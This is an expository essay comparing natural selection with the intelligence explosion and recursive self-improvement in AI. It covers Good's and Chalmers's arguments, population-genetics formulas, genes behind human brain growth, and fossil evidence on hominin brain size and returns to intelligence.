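# Biological evolution as a model for machine intelligence growth, and how it differs from self-improvement

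## Natural selection, the intelligence explosion and the reasons for comparing them

Biological evolution, the change in populations of living things over generations, produced the human brain without a plan or a designer. Since at least the early 1960s, writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have used it as evidence about how machine intelligence might grow. Some of them expect that machines will one day design machines and that progress will then speed up sharply, an outcome usually called an intelligence explosion. How useful evolution is as evidence about this outcome depends on how similar the two processes are, and they clearly differ in that brains did not design better brains.

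### Natural selection

Natural selection is change in a population that happens because some heritable variants leave more offspring than others. The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three conditions in *The Units of Selection* (1970), and Godfrey-Smith, in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007), describes this summary as perhaps the most commonly cited. Individuals must differ (variation), offspring must tend to resemble their parents in the features that matter (inheritance), and individuals with different features must survive and reproduce at different rates.

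Suppose mice live on dark rock, where owls hunt them by sight. Some mice have dark coats and some have pale coats, and pups tend to have coats like their parents'. The owls catch more of the pale mice before they breed, so the dark mice leave more pups, and the share of dark coats rises with each generation. The change would stop if any one of these conditions were missing. If all the mice were equally dark, there would be no paler mice for the owls to catch more often. If coat colour came from the dust the mice rolled in, the survivors' pups would be no darker than the previous litter. If the owls hunted by ear, dark and pale mice would breed equally well.

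Fitness is the expected number of surviving offspring of a variant, relative to others in the population. If dark mice leave 11 surviving pups for every 10 that the average mouse leaves, their fitness advantage, or selection coefficient (*s*), is 0.1. The variant reaches fixation when every mouse in the population carries it. This process requires no intention, and a mouse cannot control the coat color of its pups. Dark fur first appeared through a mutation, a chance change in the genetic material, and being useful does not make a mutation more likely to occur.

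The three conditions do not require genes, or even organisms. Lewontin concluded that anything with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve, and he cited experiments in which Spiegelman and his colleagues got RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, to evolve in a test tube. They mixed the building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that copies it and added a single RNA molecule as a template. The enzyme made occasional mistakes, and some of the miscopied molecules replicated faster than the original under particular conditions. In the presence of a substance that hinders copying, the original type took 4.1 minutes to double its numbers and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Starting from equal numbers, the mutant would outnumber the original by about 1,400 to one after 41 minutes. Without the substance, both types doubled every minute, so fitness is always relative to an environment.

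### Good's argument and what it needs

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In a lecture at IBM, Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, already remarked that people could put a good enough machine to work on designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He gave the argument its best-known form in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It runs as follows:

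1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any human being, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones in turn, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

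Step 4 does not follow directly from step 3, because a machine that designs better than people do might still be unable to improve on itself. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) fills this gap for the first round of improvement. People designed the machine, so it is at most as intelligent as the best machine that people can design. A better designer can exceed that limit, so the machine can design something more intelligent than itself.

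The same step then has to work for the successor and for each system after it. This requires the argument's most demanding assumption, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis. He later worded it more exactly, in a version that Yudkowsky (2013) quotes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*: among systems of a certain class, an increase of δ in intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems that these systems can design.

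If every machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its designer, 49 rounds produce a hundredfold increase. Chalmers also describes how the thesis might fail, with a 10 percent gain leading to only 5 percent in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. In that case the total gain never passes about 21 percent, however many rounds follow. The two cases differ in their returns, meaning the intelligence gained per unit of effort to improve it (or, in evolution, per unit of selection for it).

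Chalmers thinks diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion, but there are others. Intelligence may have an upper limit not far above the human level, or a more intelligent system may be no better at designing minds. The argument also depends on how intelligence is measured, because for almost any scale on which it succeeds there is a rescaled one, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails. Chalmers responds by restricting the thesis to scales that fit ordinary judgement. He also shows that the argument does not require intelligence to be a single property. It could use programming ability instead, as long as increases in that ability bring proportionate increases in the ability to create systems that have it.

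His positive case for the thesis is thinner. He notes that Turing's design abilities exceeded an average person's by a relatively small margin, yet Turing would design a computer and the average person nothing of importance. This makes it plausible that small differences in talent can have large effects. But the example compares two people at one moment, while the thesis concerns a chain of designers, each working on a harder problem than the last. The philosopher David Thorstad (2022) rejects the hypothesis on similar grounds in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, arguing that it rests on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth.

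Later writers usually call the process Good described recursive self-improvement. An AI system improves itself or its successors, and so becomes better at making further improvements. How fast this would happen is a separate question. Chalmers distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which the machines doing the design work run on ever faster computers. Either could in principle happen without the other. Suppose both happen, and each machine needs two years of its own thinking time to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent. The rounds then take two years, one year, six months and so on, and infinitely many would fit into four years. Chalmers notes that this is physically impossible.

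### Three uses of evolution

Evolution enters this debate in three roles, and the arguments go wrong most easily where one slides into another.

One role of the comparison is to show that human-level machine intelligence is possible. Chalmers argues that evolution produced human-level intelligence, and that if evolution could do it then people can too, "before long", meaning within centuries. Evolution needed no forethought, so designers who have it should in principle be much quicker. An opponent can reply that evolution depended on enormous luck, or on a history too complex for anyone to repeat. Chalmers accepts that such replies are open and claims only a prima facie case. The core of the argument seems secure, since a physical process did produce human brains. But that core sets no date, and it covers only progress up to the human level, where Good's argument begins.

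Evolution also provides evidence about which steps towards intelligence are hard and which are easy. Three years before his famous paper, Good (1962) argued in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* that a baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only a million of them in human form. He concluded that most of the difficulty must lie in the early steps, and that the main problem is perhaps to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. From there one could probably reach a baby "at many times the expense", and a baby Newton for a small percentage more. People would then teach the machine its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good's guess for the date was 1978, which proved wrong, so even a correct view of which steps are hardest is a poor basis for a timetable.

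Inferring difficulty from the time evolution took is unreliable, because what was slow for evolution need not be slow for an engineer. Yudkowsky gives the example of the freely rotating wheel, which has evolved only a handful of times because half a wheel is of little use to an animal. Engineers reach it easily because they can hold a whole design in mind. Yudkowsky still thinks the record of the hominins, the human lineage after its split from the chimpanzee lineage, is informative about the returns to further selection, and he sees no sign in it that later gains in cognition required exponentially more selection than earlier ones. Such evidence bears on how improvable brains were, even if the process improving AI is nothing like natural selection.

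The most ambitious use of evolution is as a model of how machine intelligence grows. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) called the evolutionary past the best analogy he could see for the arrival of machines more intelligent than people. He based the comparison on speed. Under natural selection, he wrote, "the world acts as its own simulator", so a variant is tested only when an animal that has it lives or dies. People can run "what if's" in their heads and discard a bad plan without suffering its results, and Vinge held that they solve many problems thousands of times faster than selection does. He thought that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would open a regime as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals.

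Vinge was comparing the time it takes to test an idea. He gave no measurement for "thousands of times", but it is hard to dispute that people are faster than natural selection. Faster testing would explain a sudden jump in the pace of change, such as the one between the evolution of claws and teeth and the development of human technology. Good's loop also requires the thing that runs the simulations to use them to build a better simulator, which people have not done with their brains. Yudkowsky points out that people gained from agriculture, science and computers but could not use those gains to make their brains larger or their neurons faster.

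Evolution can fail as a model of growth and still serve the other two uses. A complete record of the human lineage, with every mutation that affected the brain and the advantage each one gave, would prove that a physical process can produce intelligence. It would also show how much selection each gain required, which is evidence about returns. But the pace at which brains improved depended on how often useful mutations arose, how strongly the environment favoured them and how long parents took to raise children. If the parents' intelligence affected none of these, the record's growth curve would describe a process that improved brains without itself improving. Extending that curve to a machine that designs its successor would leave out the feature Good's argument depends on, which is that a more intelligent machine is better at designing machines.

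The main objection to the analogy is that selection acted on brains from outside, and no brain chose its own mutations. A clever hominin might leave more children than its neighbours, but its cleverness did not make the next mutation any better. Chalmers allows in a footnote that evolution might count as an "indirect example" of less intelligent systems creating more intelligent ones, through reproduction, variation and selection, but he sets it aside because he takes "creation" to involve a more direct mechanism.

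### Four questions for every case

Yudkowsky warns against searching history for another episode whose growth curve has the desired shape. Chess programs, computer chips, economies and hominin brains have all improved along different curves, and he sees no reason to treat any one of them as the pattern for AI. He proposes looking instead for what caused each curve. The comparison with evolution is still useful for this, because four questions about causes apply equally to a population of mice, a human culture and a company that trains AI models.

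The changes in the mice come from mutation and from the reshuffling of genes when two parents breed, while those in Good's scenario come from the machine's design work.

Owls determine which changes stay in the mice by leaving some alive to breed. Good did not discuss how his machine would tell a better successor from a worse one. This omission matters because a designer with many ideas but no reliable way to test them would make little progress. The machine might also have to run its tests in the real world, which would limit how fast it could work. Vinge expected simulation to remove this constraint.

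The mice and the machine differ most in whether an improved system gets better at making the next change. A darker coat leaves the next mutation as random as before, whereas the proportionality thesis amounts to the claim that each machine designs better than the one that made it, by enough to keep the process going. In an intermediate case, an improved system might speed up the testing of changes without influencing where they come from, or it might help with part of the design work while people do the rest.

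*How long does a round take?* This is the generation time, the time from one system to the successor it helps to make. It is months for mice and two or three decades for people. A short generation time multiplies whatever each round yields, but it cannot make up for a "no" to the previous question. Spiegelman's RNA doubled once a minute, roughly ten million times faster than a human generation, but this speed only produced more copying errors per hour, and the errors were no more likely to be improvements.

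## How natural selection built the human brain without foresight

A human generation lasts about 25 years, and a useful mutation needs hundreds of generations to spread, if it spreads at all. Population genetics, the mathematical study of how variants become more or less common in a population, has simple formulas for the chance that a mutation will spread and the time it will take. These formulas explain how brains could improve even though no part of the process aimed at better brains.

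### One useful mutation

Suppose a mutation arises in one member of a hominin population of 500,000, and its bearers leave 3 percent more offspring than average (*s* = 0.03). The mutation will probably disappear. In a population of constant size, an ordinary copy of a gene leaves an average of one copy in the next generation and the new variant leaves 1.03, but the actual number varies by chance. A bearer may die young or pass on only the old version. If the number of copies follows a Poisson distribution, the first copy has a 36 percent chance of leaving none. A mutation with no advantage has a 37 percent chance, so the advantage hardly matters at this stage.

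Let *p* be the chance that a copy founds a line that never dies out. A line dies out only if the lines of all its offspring copies do, which under the same distribution means that

1 − *p* = e^(−(1 + *s*)*p*).

For small *s* the solution is close to *p* = 2*s*, a rule known as Haldane's formula. The mutation therefore has about a 6 percent chance of reaching fixation, whatever the population size. *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* describes a simulation that checked the formula with a population of 250,000 and 200,000 repeats for each value of *s*. The results followed the 2*s* line for small advantages and fell below it for larger ones, as they must, because a probability cannot exceed 1.

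The rule also assumes a standard amount of random variation in how many offspring parents have. *Haldane’s formula in Cannings models* gives the general version, 2*s*/ρ², where ρ² is the variance in the number of offspring. If a few lucky parents produce most of the next generation, a useful mutation is more likely to vanish. *The Accumulation of Beneficial Mutations and Convergence to a Poisson Process* (2024) uses a different model of reproduction and gives roughly *s*, half the usual figure.

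A mutation that escapes early loss spreads slowly at first. Its copies increase by 3 percent per generation, doubling about every 23 generations. At that rate, one copy would become half a million in ln *N* / *s* generations, or about 437. Growth slows once the variant is common, because its bearers then compete mostly with one another. The old version takes about as long to disappear as the new one took to become common, so the usual estimate for the whole process is 2 ln *N* / *s* generations, which here is about 875 generations, or some 22,000 years. Yudkowsky gives the same example in the essay *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, along with a slower one in which a mutation with a 1 percent advantage in a population of a million takes 2,763 generations, or about 69,000 years.

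These are rough figures. *An accurate model for genetic hitch-hiking* (2007) derives a more accurate formula, 2[ln(2*Ns*) + 0.577]/*s*, which lowers the example to about 730 generations. The time is shorter because the mutations that survive tend to be those that happened to spread quickly at first, an effect that *Logarithmic scaling of selective sweep curves* (2026) analyses in detail. Recessive variants, which help only individuals who inherit a copy from both parents, take far longer to spread because almost nobody has two copies while the variant is rare. The formula in *Selective sweeps for recessive alleles and for other modes of dominance* (2010) gives about 9,000 generations for the same advantage and population, or more than 220,000 years.

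The population also has to wait for the mutation to occur. Yudkowsky uses a rate of one copying error per 100 million DNA letters per generation. At that rate, a particular mutation occurs about once every 200 generations in a population of 500,000. Only about one occurrence in 17 succeeds, so the average wait for a successful one is about 3,300 generations. Each person carries two copies of the genome, which halves the wait, but it is still longer than the time the mutation then takes to spread.

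### The Price equation

The spread of a single mutation is a special case of a more general rule, the Price equation. It applies to any measurable characteristic *z*, such as brain volume:

change in the average of *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*z*′ − *z*)

Here *w* is a parent's relative fitness, which is its number of offspring divided by the population average, and *z*′ is the average *z* of that parent's offspring. The covariance, Cov, is positive when parents with a high *z* tend to have more offspring. E is an average over parents, weighted by their number of offspring.

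The covariance term measures the effect of selection. If parents with larger brains have more children, and the children's brains are the same size as their parents', average brain size rises by the covariance alone. The other term covers everything that makes offspring differ from their parents, above all mutation. If mutations leave children with slightly smaller brains than their parents, this term is negative and cancels part of the gain.

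For the 3 percent mutation, *z* can be 1 for individuals that carry it and 0 for the rest. The covariance then raises the mutation's share of the population by about 0.74 percentage points per generation when half the population carries it, but by only 0.03 points when 1 percent does. Selection is slow when nearly all individuals are alike, so the beginning and end of the spread take up most of the 875 generations.

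Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives the equation and then sets *z* equal to fitness. Without mutation, average fitness rises until the whole population matches the fittest variant present at the start. Fitter variants can arise only through mutation, and most mutations are harmful.

In Good's scenario, the gains come through the same term, E(*z*′ − *z*), which is positive when a machine designs a successor more intelligent than itself. The proportionality thesis requires the term to stay positive in every later round. A hominin's intelligence, by contrast, did not bias its children's mutations toward greater intelligence. Harris then models AI systems for which variation is directed instead of random.

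### Why complex machinery comes slowly

The fixation formulas assume a variant that is useful by itself, but the parts of a complex organ depend on one another. In an example from *Evolutions Are Stupid*, variant B gives a 5 percent advantage to individuals that also carry variant A, and none to anyone else. While only 1 percent of the population has A, B's average advantage is 0.05 percent and its chance of fixation is 0.1 percent. Once everyone has A, B's chance of fixation is 10 percent.

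B must therefore wait for A to spread, and a variant C that needs both must wait for B as well. If a later version of A comes to rely on B and C, the mechanism will fail when any part is missing, although each change was useful when it arose. Yudkowsky calls this limit on sequential changes serial depth. He estimates that a few hundred thousand generations separate humans and chimpanzees. At 875 generations per step, that allows only a few hundred sequential steps, before counting the wait for each mutation.

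Variants that do not depend on one another can spread at the same time, because sexual reproduction keeps recombining them. Intense selection on brains could therefore have produced many separate adjustments at once without producing a new organ. Yudkowsky thinks this is why the human brain looks like an enlarged chimpanzee brain with small modifications, even if hominins were under much stronger selection for cognition than their relatives.

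Each intermediate form must also benefit the organism, or at least do too little harm to be eliminated. This is why freely rotating wheels are rare in nature. According to the essay, they have evolved only three times. One occurs in ATP synthase, a molecule that makes the fuel used by cells. Such a molecule assembles itself from parts, whereas a wheel the size of a limb would have to grow out of living tissue and be useful to the animal at every stage.

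### Two gene duplications linked to brain growth

When a cell copies its DNA, it sometimes duplicates a stretch by mistake. The spare copy can then change while the original keeps its function. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* reports hundreds of duplications that may contain working genes in each ape lineage. Experiments have linked four of the human gene families that expanded this way to the growth of the frontal cortex, including the families of the genes ARHGAP11B and NOTCH2NL.

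ARHGAP11B began about five million years ago as an incomplete copy of another gene, ARHGAP11A. According to the review *Human-Specific Genes, Cortical Progenitor Cells, and Microcephaly*, the copy contained only the first 8 of the original's 12 segments and could not make brain cells multiply. Later, a single DNA letter changed from C to G, creating a new cutting point in the gene's RNA, the working copy from which the cell builds the protein. As a result, the cell removed 55 letters from the RNA and built a protein with a different ending.

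This altered protein increases the number of basal progenitors in the fetal brain. These cells divide to produce neurons for the neocortex, the outer layer most closely associated with higher cognition. The protein works in the mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy, and the review *Transcriptional Regulators and Human-Specific/Primate-Specific Genes in Neocortical Neurogenesis* attributes the extra progenitors to a shift in metabolism.

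Researchers have tested the gene in several animals that lack it. *Genes and Mechanisms Involved in the Generation and Amplification of Basal Radial Glial Cells* reports that mouse embryos given the gene grew more progenitors, and that some of their normally smooth brains developed folds. In *Human-specific ARHGAP11B induces hallmarks of neocortical expansion in developing ferret neocortex*, Kalebic, Gilardi and colleagues (2018) found that the gene lengthened the period in which ferrets produce neurons and increased the number of neurons in the upper layers. In marmoset monkeys, it enlarged the neocortex even at natural levels of activity.

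Chimpanzees provide the closest comparison, but researchers cannot obtain fetal chimpanzee brains for experiments. Fischer, Fernández Ortuño and colleagues (2022), in *Human‐specific ARHGAP11B ensures human‐like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids*, therefore used organoids, pieces of brain-like tissue a few millimetres across, grown from stem cells. They inserted ARHGAP11B into nine chimpanzee organoids and compared them with nine controls. Two days later, the share of basal progenitors among the descendants of the treated cells was double that in the controls. When they blocked the gene's protein in human organoids, basal progenitors fell to the chimpanzee level.

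Fischer and colleagues conclude that the gene was a major contributor to the growth of the neocortex. The evidence that it increases progenitors is good, because adding the gene and blocking it had opposite effects. The evidence that it contributed to the size of the adult human brain is weaker, because most of the organoids came from one human and one chimpanzee cell line and the researchers followed them for only days after treatment. The marmoset result makes that contribution more plausible. None of these experiments measured how many more children the mutation's first carriers had, so its selection coefficient is unknown.

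NOTCH2NL arose from partial copies of NOTCH2, a gene involved in communication between cells. Its proteins keep progenitor cells dividing for longer before they turn into neurons. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* describes experiments in which extra NOTCH2NL increased the number of progenitors in developing mouse brains, while human organoids without two of the copies produced neurons too early. The review also reports that 72 percent of people with a deletion in the surrounding stretch of chromosome 1 have unusually small heads, and 42 percent of those with a duplication have unusually large ones. This stretch contains other genes that affect the brain, so NOTCH2NL may account for only part of the effect.

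Real, Hebbar and colleagues (2026), in *Genetic diversity and regulatory features of human-specific NOTCH2NL duplications*, compared this region in 70 human and 12 ape genome sequences. They found that several ape lineages had duplicated it independently, and counted 26 copies in the other apes. Only the human lineage appears to have copies that produce a stable protein, which date from 2.2 to 3.7 million years ago. The likely reason is that four DNA letters were deleted in the human lineage, a mutation absent in the other apes. Similar duplications thus arose by chance in several lineages, and another chance mutation made them useful in one.

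The history of ARHGAP11B also complicates the rule that every intermediate form must provide an advantage. The original copy had no effect on progenitors, yet it lasted until the C-to-G change occurred. It may have had some other use or survived by luck, since even a variant with no advantage occasionally spreads through a whole population. Selection can build on such variants, but it cannot preserve them for a future use.

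### The argument that brains did not improve themselves

The objection to treating brain evolution as a precedent for an intelligence explosion can now take the form of an argument:

1. Selection does not look ahead. It favours variants for their present effects, and mutations do not arise because they are needed.
2. What a brain learns during its life is not written into the genes it passes on.
3. Brains had no access to their own design.
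4. Selection rewarded offspring, not intelligence.
5. Therefore the evolution of the brain was not self-improvement.

Natural selection has no foresight. Populations can evolve higher or lower mutation rates, but a higher rate only produces more variants, without directing any of them towards a future need. Nor can selection plan for the good of the whole species. Yudkowsky points out in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* that a gene whose bearer saves the entire species does not become more common as a result. Everyone benefits equally, so carriers of the gene gain no fitness relative to non-carriers.

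The premise about learning is also correct. Learning changes the connections between neurons, and the egg and sperm cells that carry the genes contain no record of those connections. Some chemical marks on DNA pass from parents to offspring, but biologists know of no way for a learned skill to be encoded in the DNA sequence itself.

Learning can still steer selection, however, through the Baldwin effect, named after the American psychologist James Mark Baldwin. For example, a mutation for a stronger thumb might give a 5 percent advantage only to hominins who have learned to crack nuts with stones. The mutation would have a 0.1 percent chance of fixation if 1 percent of the population cracked nuts, and a 10 percent chance if everyone did. The learned habit has the same role as variant A in the earlier example, but it can spread within a lifetime instead of taking a thousand generations.

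Learning takes time and involves mistakes, so a mutation that makes a skill easier to learn is an advantage. Over many generations, such mutations can make a behaviour that once required long practice develop with almost no teaching. Mutation and selection alone produce this change, although it looks as if the genes had absorbed what the ancestors learned.

The Baldwin effect weakens the inference from the premises to the conclusion. What brains learned influenced which mutations spread, including, in principle, mutations that affected the brain, so a cleverer population could have changed the selection acting on its descendants' brains. But learning did not change the source of the mutations. Cracking nuts, for example, did not make the mutation for a stronger thumb arise more often.

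Mate choice qualifies the premise about access in a similar way. Hominins could not read or edit their genes, but they used their brains to judge other brains when choosing partners. Yudkowsky discusses the possibility of runaway sexual selection, in which everyone prefers the partner who seems even slightly cleverer, so a small gain in intelligence would bring a disproportionately large gain in offspring. He notes that a machine working on a scientific problem would get no such disproportionate benefit from being slightly better. Mate choice could speed up the spread of existing gene variants, but hominins could not use it to design new ones.

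The premise that selection rewarded offspring is also true. A mutation that made its bearers more intelligent but left them with fewer surviving children would have disappeared. But this premise supports the conclusion less than the others do. If hominins had been able to redesign their brains, and only the redesigns that led to more children had lasted, the process would still have been a form of self-improvement. The premise matters more for judging how fast brains could have improved, because selection for intelligence was only as strong as the link between intelligence and reproduction.

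*Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (Abramsky, Banzhaf and colleagues, 2025) describes living systems as self-modifying, and its examples include organisms that evolve over generations into different ones with altered DNA. The hominin lineage modified itself in that sense, but it did not undergo recursive self-improvement, because brains had some effect on which mutations spread but did not produce the mutations or improve them.

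### Designers, evolution and luck

Yudkowsky argues that every step towards intelligence should be easier for engineers than it was for natural selection. A programmer can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, change several parts at once, and prepare one part for another that does not exist yet. A single test can show where a problem lies. The programmer can also publish the result for others to copy, whereas an improvement that evolves in one species, such as a snake's better venom, does not help foxes evolve.

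Evolution took far longer to reach *Homo erectus*, an earlier hominin, than to get from there to *Homo sapiens*. Yudkowsky would therefore be astonished if engineers needed eighty years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus* and then another ninety to reach the level of *Homo sapiens*. He concedes that this could happen if the early steps were vastly easier for engineers than for evolution and the later steps only slightly easier. He considers this improbable because no evidence points to such an irregularity, and because humans and chimpanzees share most of their brain architecture.

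The blogger Alexander Kruel takes the opposite side in *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*. He grants that intelligence can pursue goals, think ahead, run experiments, copy other people's solutions and reach designs whose intermediate forms would not survive. But he argues that these abilities help most when the designer roughly knows what to look for. Intelligence and evolution both depend on "dumb luck" to find anything really new, in his view, and a dramatic improvement in intelligence would require that kind of discovery. He compares intelligence to a searchlight. An intelligence explosion could continue only if each increase in brightness extended the light's reach by more than the distance to the next discovery grew.

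Kruel's main example is flight. He argues that aircraft have never been strongly superior to birds and insects, which are more manoeuvrable and use less energy. In reply to the point that a large cargo plane can lift more for its weight than an eagle, he says that the eagle can seize its load from a mountainside or out of the water. A commenter objected that lifting power is a poor measure of design, because physics makes small things stronger for their weight than large ones. Kruel also asked why no program had taught itself chess from the rules alone, and a later commenter pointed out that one since had.

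Even if all improvements to a mind began as lucky accidents, designers would still have a large advantage over natural selection in keeping and spreading them. The hominin population in the earlier example lost the 3 percent mutation about 16 times for every time it kept it, and then needed 875 generations to spread it. An engineer who stumbles on an equally useful change can save it at once and copy it into every machine.

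Yudkowsky's claim that every step is easier for engineers than for evolution is nevertheless stronger than his evidence. He admits in his essay that engineers cannot build a self-replicating system the size of a butterfly, which evolution managed long ago. He can reply that evolution had an enormous head start, but his claim remains an expectation until engineers have matched such systems.

Kruel's searchlight also raises the problem of diminishing returns, which a comparison with evolution cannot settle. Yudkowsky compares two methods at the same step, but an intelligence explosion depends on how one method's gains change from step to step. Engineers could outperform natural selection at every step and still see their gains shrink, as in Chalmers's series of 10, 5 and 2.5 percent.

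## What the fossil record of brain growth says about returns to intelligence

Biologists know of only one lineage that went from the intelligence of an ape to that of a human. If each gain had required far more selection than the one before, progress in that lineage should have slowed over the millions of years the change took. Brains do not fossilise, so researchers estimate their size from fossil skulls, since the space inside a skull is only slightly larger than the brain it held.

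### Skull volumes over seven million years

Researchers measure this space by making a cast of it and seeing how much water the cast displaces, or by scanning the skull and calculating the volume. Both methods often require reconstructing missing parts first, and the results sometimes differ. A skull from Ngawi in Java measured 870 millilitres (ml) with water and 959 ml with a scan. The volumes in this table come from *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023).

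| Species | Approximate date | Mean volume (ml) | Range (ml) | Skulls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* | 7 million years ago | 360–370 | – | 1 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9 to 3.0 million years ago | 446 | 387–550 | 4 |
| *Homo habilis* | from just over 2 million years ago | 609 | 509–687 | 6 |
| *Homo erectus* (Java and China) | from about 1.7 million years ago | 959 | 780–1,225 | 15 |
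| Neanderthals | until about 40,000 years ago | 1,415 | 1,172–1,740 | 25 |
| *Homo sapiens* before the end of the last ice age | 300,000 to 12,000 years ago | 1,499 | 1,285–1,775 | 29 |
| *Homo sapiens* today | present | 1,330 | 1,250–1,730 | over 500 |

The brain of *Australopithecus afarensis* was only about 10 percent larger than that of a modern chimpanzee, which averages 405 ml. Most of the growth came in the last two million years or so. The early samples are very small. Four skulls represent *A. afarensis*, which lasted some 900,000 years, so a few new finds could shift its average noticeably.

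Some late hominins also had small brains. *Homo naledi* lived in southern Africa around 300,000 years ago, and its two measured skulls have an average brain volume of 512 ml. The only measured skull of *Homo floresiensis*, from the Indonesian island of Flores, is about 100,000 years old and has a brain volume of 426 ml. Tattersall and his colleagues think that neither species belongs in the genus *Homo*.

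### Steady growth or jumps

Hominin brains may have grown gradually, or they may have grown in short bursts between long periods without change, a pattern palaeontologists call punctuated equilibrium. Average brain size across all hominins could also rise without any species changing, if large-brained species appeared and small-brained ones died out. According to *Through Time and Across Traits*, Stephen Jay Gould and Niles Eldredge, who proposed punctuated equilibrium, explained the hominin trend this way.

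Du, Zipkin and colleagues (2018) tested these possibilities in *Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent*, using skulls from 3.2 million to 500,000 years ago. The sample contained 94 fossils, according to Lab Manager's *Brain Size of Human Ancestors Evolved Gradually Over 3 Million Years*. Of six statistical models, steady growth fitted best by far. The researchers then separated growth within lineages from the arrival and disappearance of species. Growth within lineages accounted for 88 percent of the increase in brain size if they sorted the fossils into few species, and 64 percent if they recognised more.

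Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, reached a similar result with 285 skulls. They repeated the analysis on 1,000 versions of the data, each with a different possible family tree, because experts disagree about dates, body weights and family relationships. Within species, brains grew over time relative to body size, and they grew faster in later species than in earlier ones. The appearance of new species did not help predict brain size.

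Tattersall and colleagues still describe brain growth as extremely episodic. They argue that researchers group too many fossils into too few species, which makes separate lineages look like one continuous line. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, also finds alternating phases, with little change until 2 million years ago, growth until 1.5 million, little change again until 700,000, and then growth until about 10,000 years ago.

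Part of this disagreement is about the length of time over which researchers average. Du and colleagues calculated how much brains would grow if selection favoured larger ones continuously. Their formula for the proportional change is

(1 + *eβ*)^*t*,

where *β* is the strength of selection, *e* measures how strongly brain size responds to it, and *t* is the number of generations. They took *β* = 0.28, a median from studies of many traits, and *e* = 0.00006, an estimate from modern humans. Over 300,000 years, or about 11,110 generations, brains would grow by a factor of 1.2. Growth within the fossil lineages was slower than this in every interval except the one from 1.7 to 1.4 million years ago. Du and colleagues infer that bursts of selection for larger brains alternated with periods of little change, too briefly for the fossils to show them separately.

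Whether growth sped up or slowed down matters more for the question of returns. In *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021) used 985 skulls to look for dates when the growth rate changed. Their rates correspond to growth of about 7 percent per million years before 2.1 million years ago, 124 percent from then until 1.5 million years ago, and 55 percent since. This looks like a slowdown after 1.5 million years ago, whereas Püschel and colleagues found acceleration, as did *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*. Those two analyses measured brain size relative to body size and accounted for how the species are related, while DeSilva's did neither. But even by DeSilva's figures, brains grew several times faster in the last 1.5 million years than before 2.1 million years ago, when they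 were a third of the size.

### Whether human brains have shrunk

DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues also found that human brains began to shrink about 3,000 years ago. They estimated that brains shrank fifty times faster than they had ever grown, and at that rate they would have lost about 11 percent of their volume by now.

Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction*, objected that the data were too uneven to show that human brains shrank about 3,000 years ago. More than half of the skulls (578) came from the last 100 years, and only 23 came from between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago. They kept only the *Homo sapiens* skulls, averaged those from each century, and found no change around 3,000 years ago. They argued that brain size has been stable for 300,000 years.

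In *Human brains have shrunk*, DeSilva, Fannin and colleagues (2023) accepted that the surplus of recent skulls could have distorted the date of the decline. But they pointed out that averaging by century gives one unusual skull from a poorly sampled century as much weight as hundreds from another. In their revised collection, 136 skulls from before the end of the last ice age averaged 1,458 ml, and later skulls were significantly smaller. The difference remained when they used two larger sets of modern measurements. They put the loss at 100 to 150 ml. They also listed 19 earlier studies that had found a decline, by 8.5 percent on average.

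The evidence for a decline in brain size is good, since many samples from different parts of the world agree. The date is much less certain, because comparing ice-age skulls with modern ones cannot show when the change happened, and few skulls come from the centuries that matter. However, the reply cites a separate collection of about 14,000 skulls in which most of the decline also falls within the last 3,000 years. Both sides agree that *Homo sapiens* brains showed no trend in size before the end of the ice age. This fits poorly with Püschel and colleagues' finding that *Homo sapiens* was among the species whose brains grew fastest.

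Smaller bodies explain only part of the decline. DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues cite an estimate that losing about 5 kilograms of body weight would have reduced the brain by 22 ml. They suggest that people needed less brain tissue once they could rely on knowledge stored in their society. If they are right, the benefits of extra brain tissue no longer outweighed its drawbacks, at least under those conditions.

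### The argument from time and energy

Yudkowsky uses the hominin fossil record to argue against a view he calls the "intelligence fizzle". On this view, each equal gain in performance requires multiplying the computing power or effort used, so an AI that applied its gains to improving itself would get less from each round and soon level off.

If the same pattern held for minds in general, brain evolution should have shown it. Selection took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million to get to *Homo sapiens*. If the second gain was at least comparable to the first, it did not require ten times as much evolution. Brains also grew only about fourfold, so running all the new algorithms did not require brains a hundred times larger.

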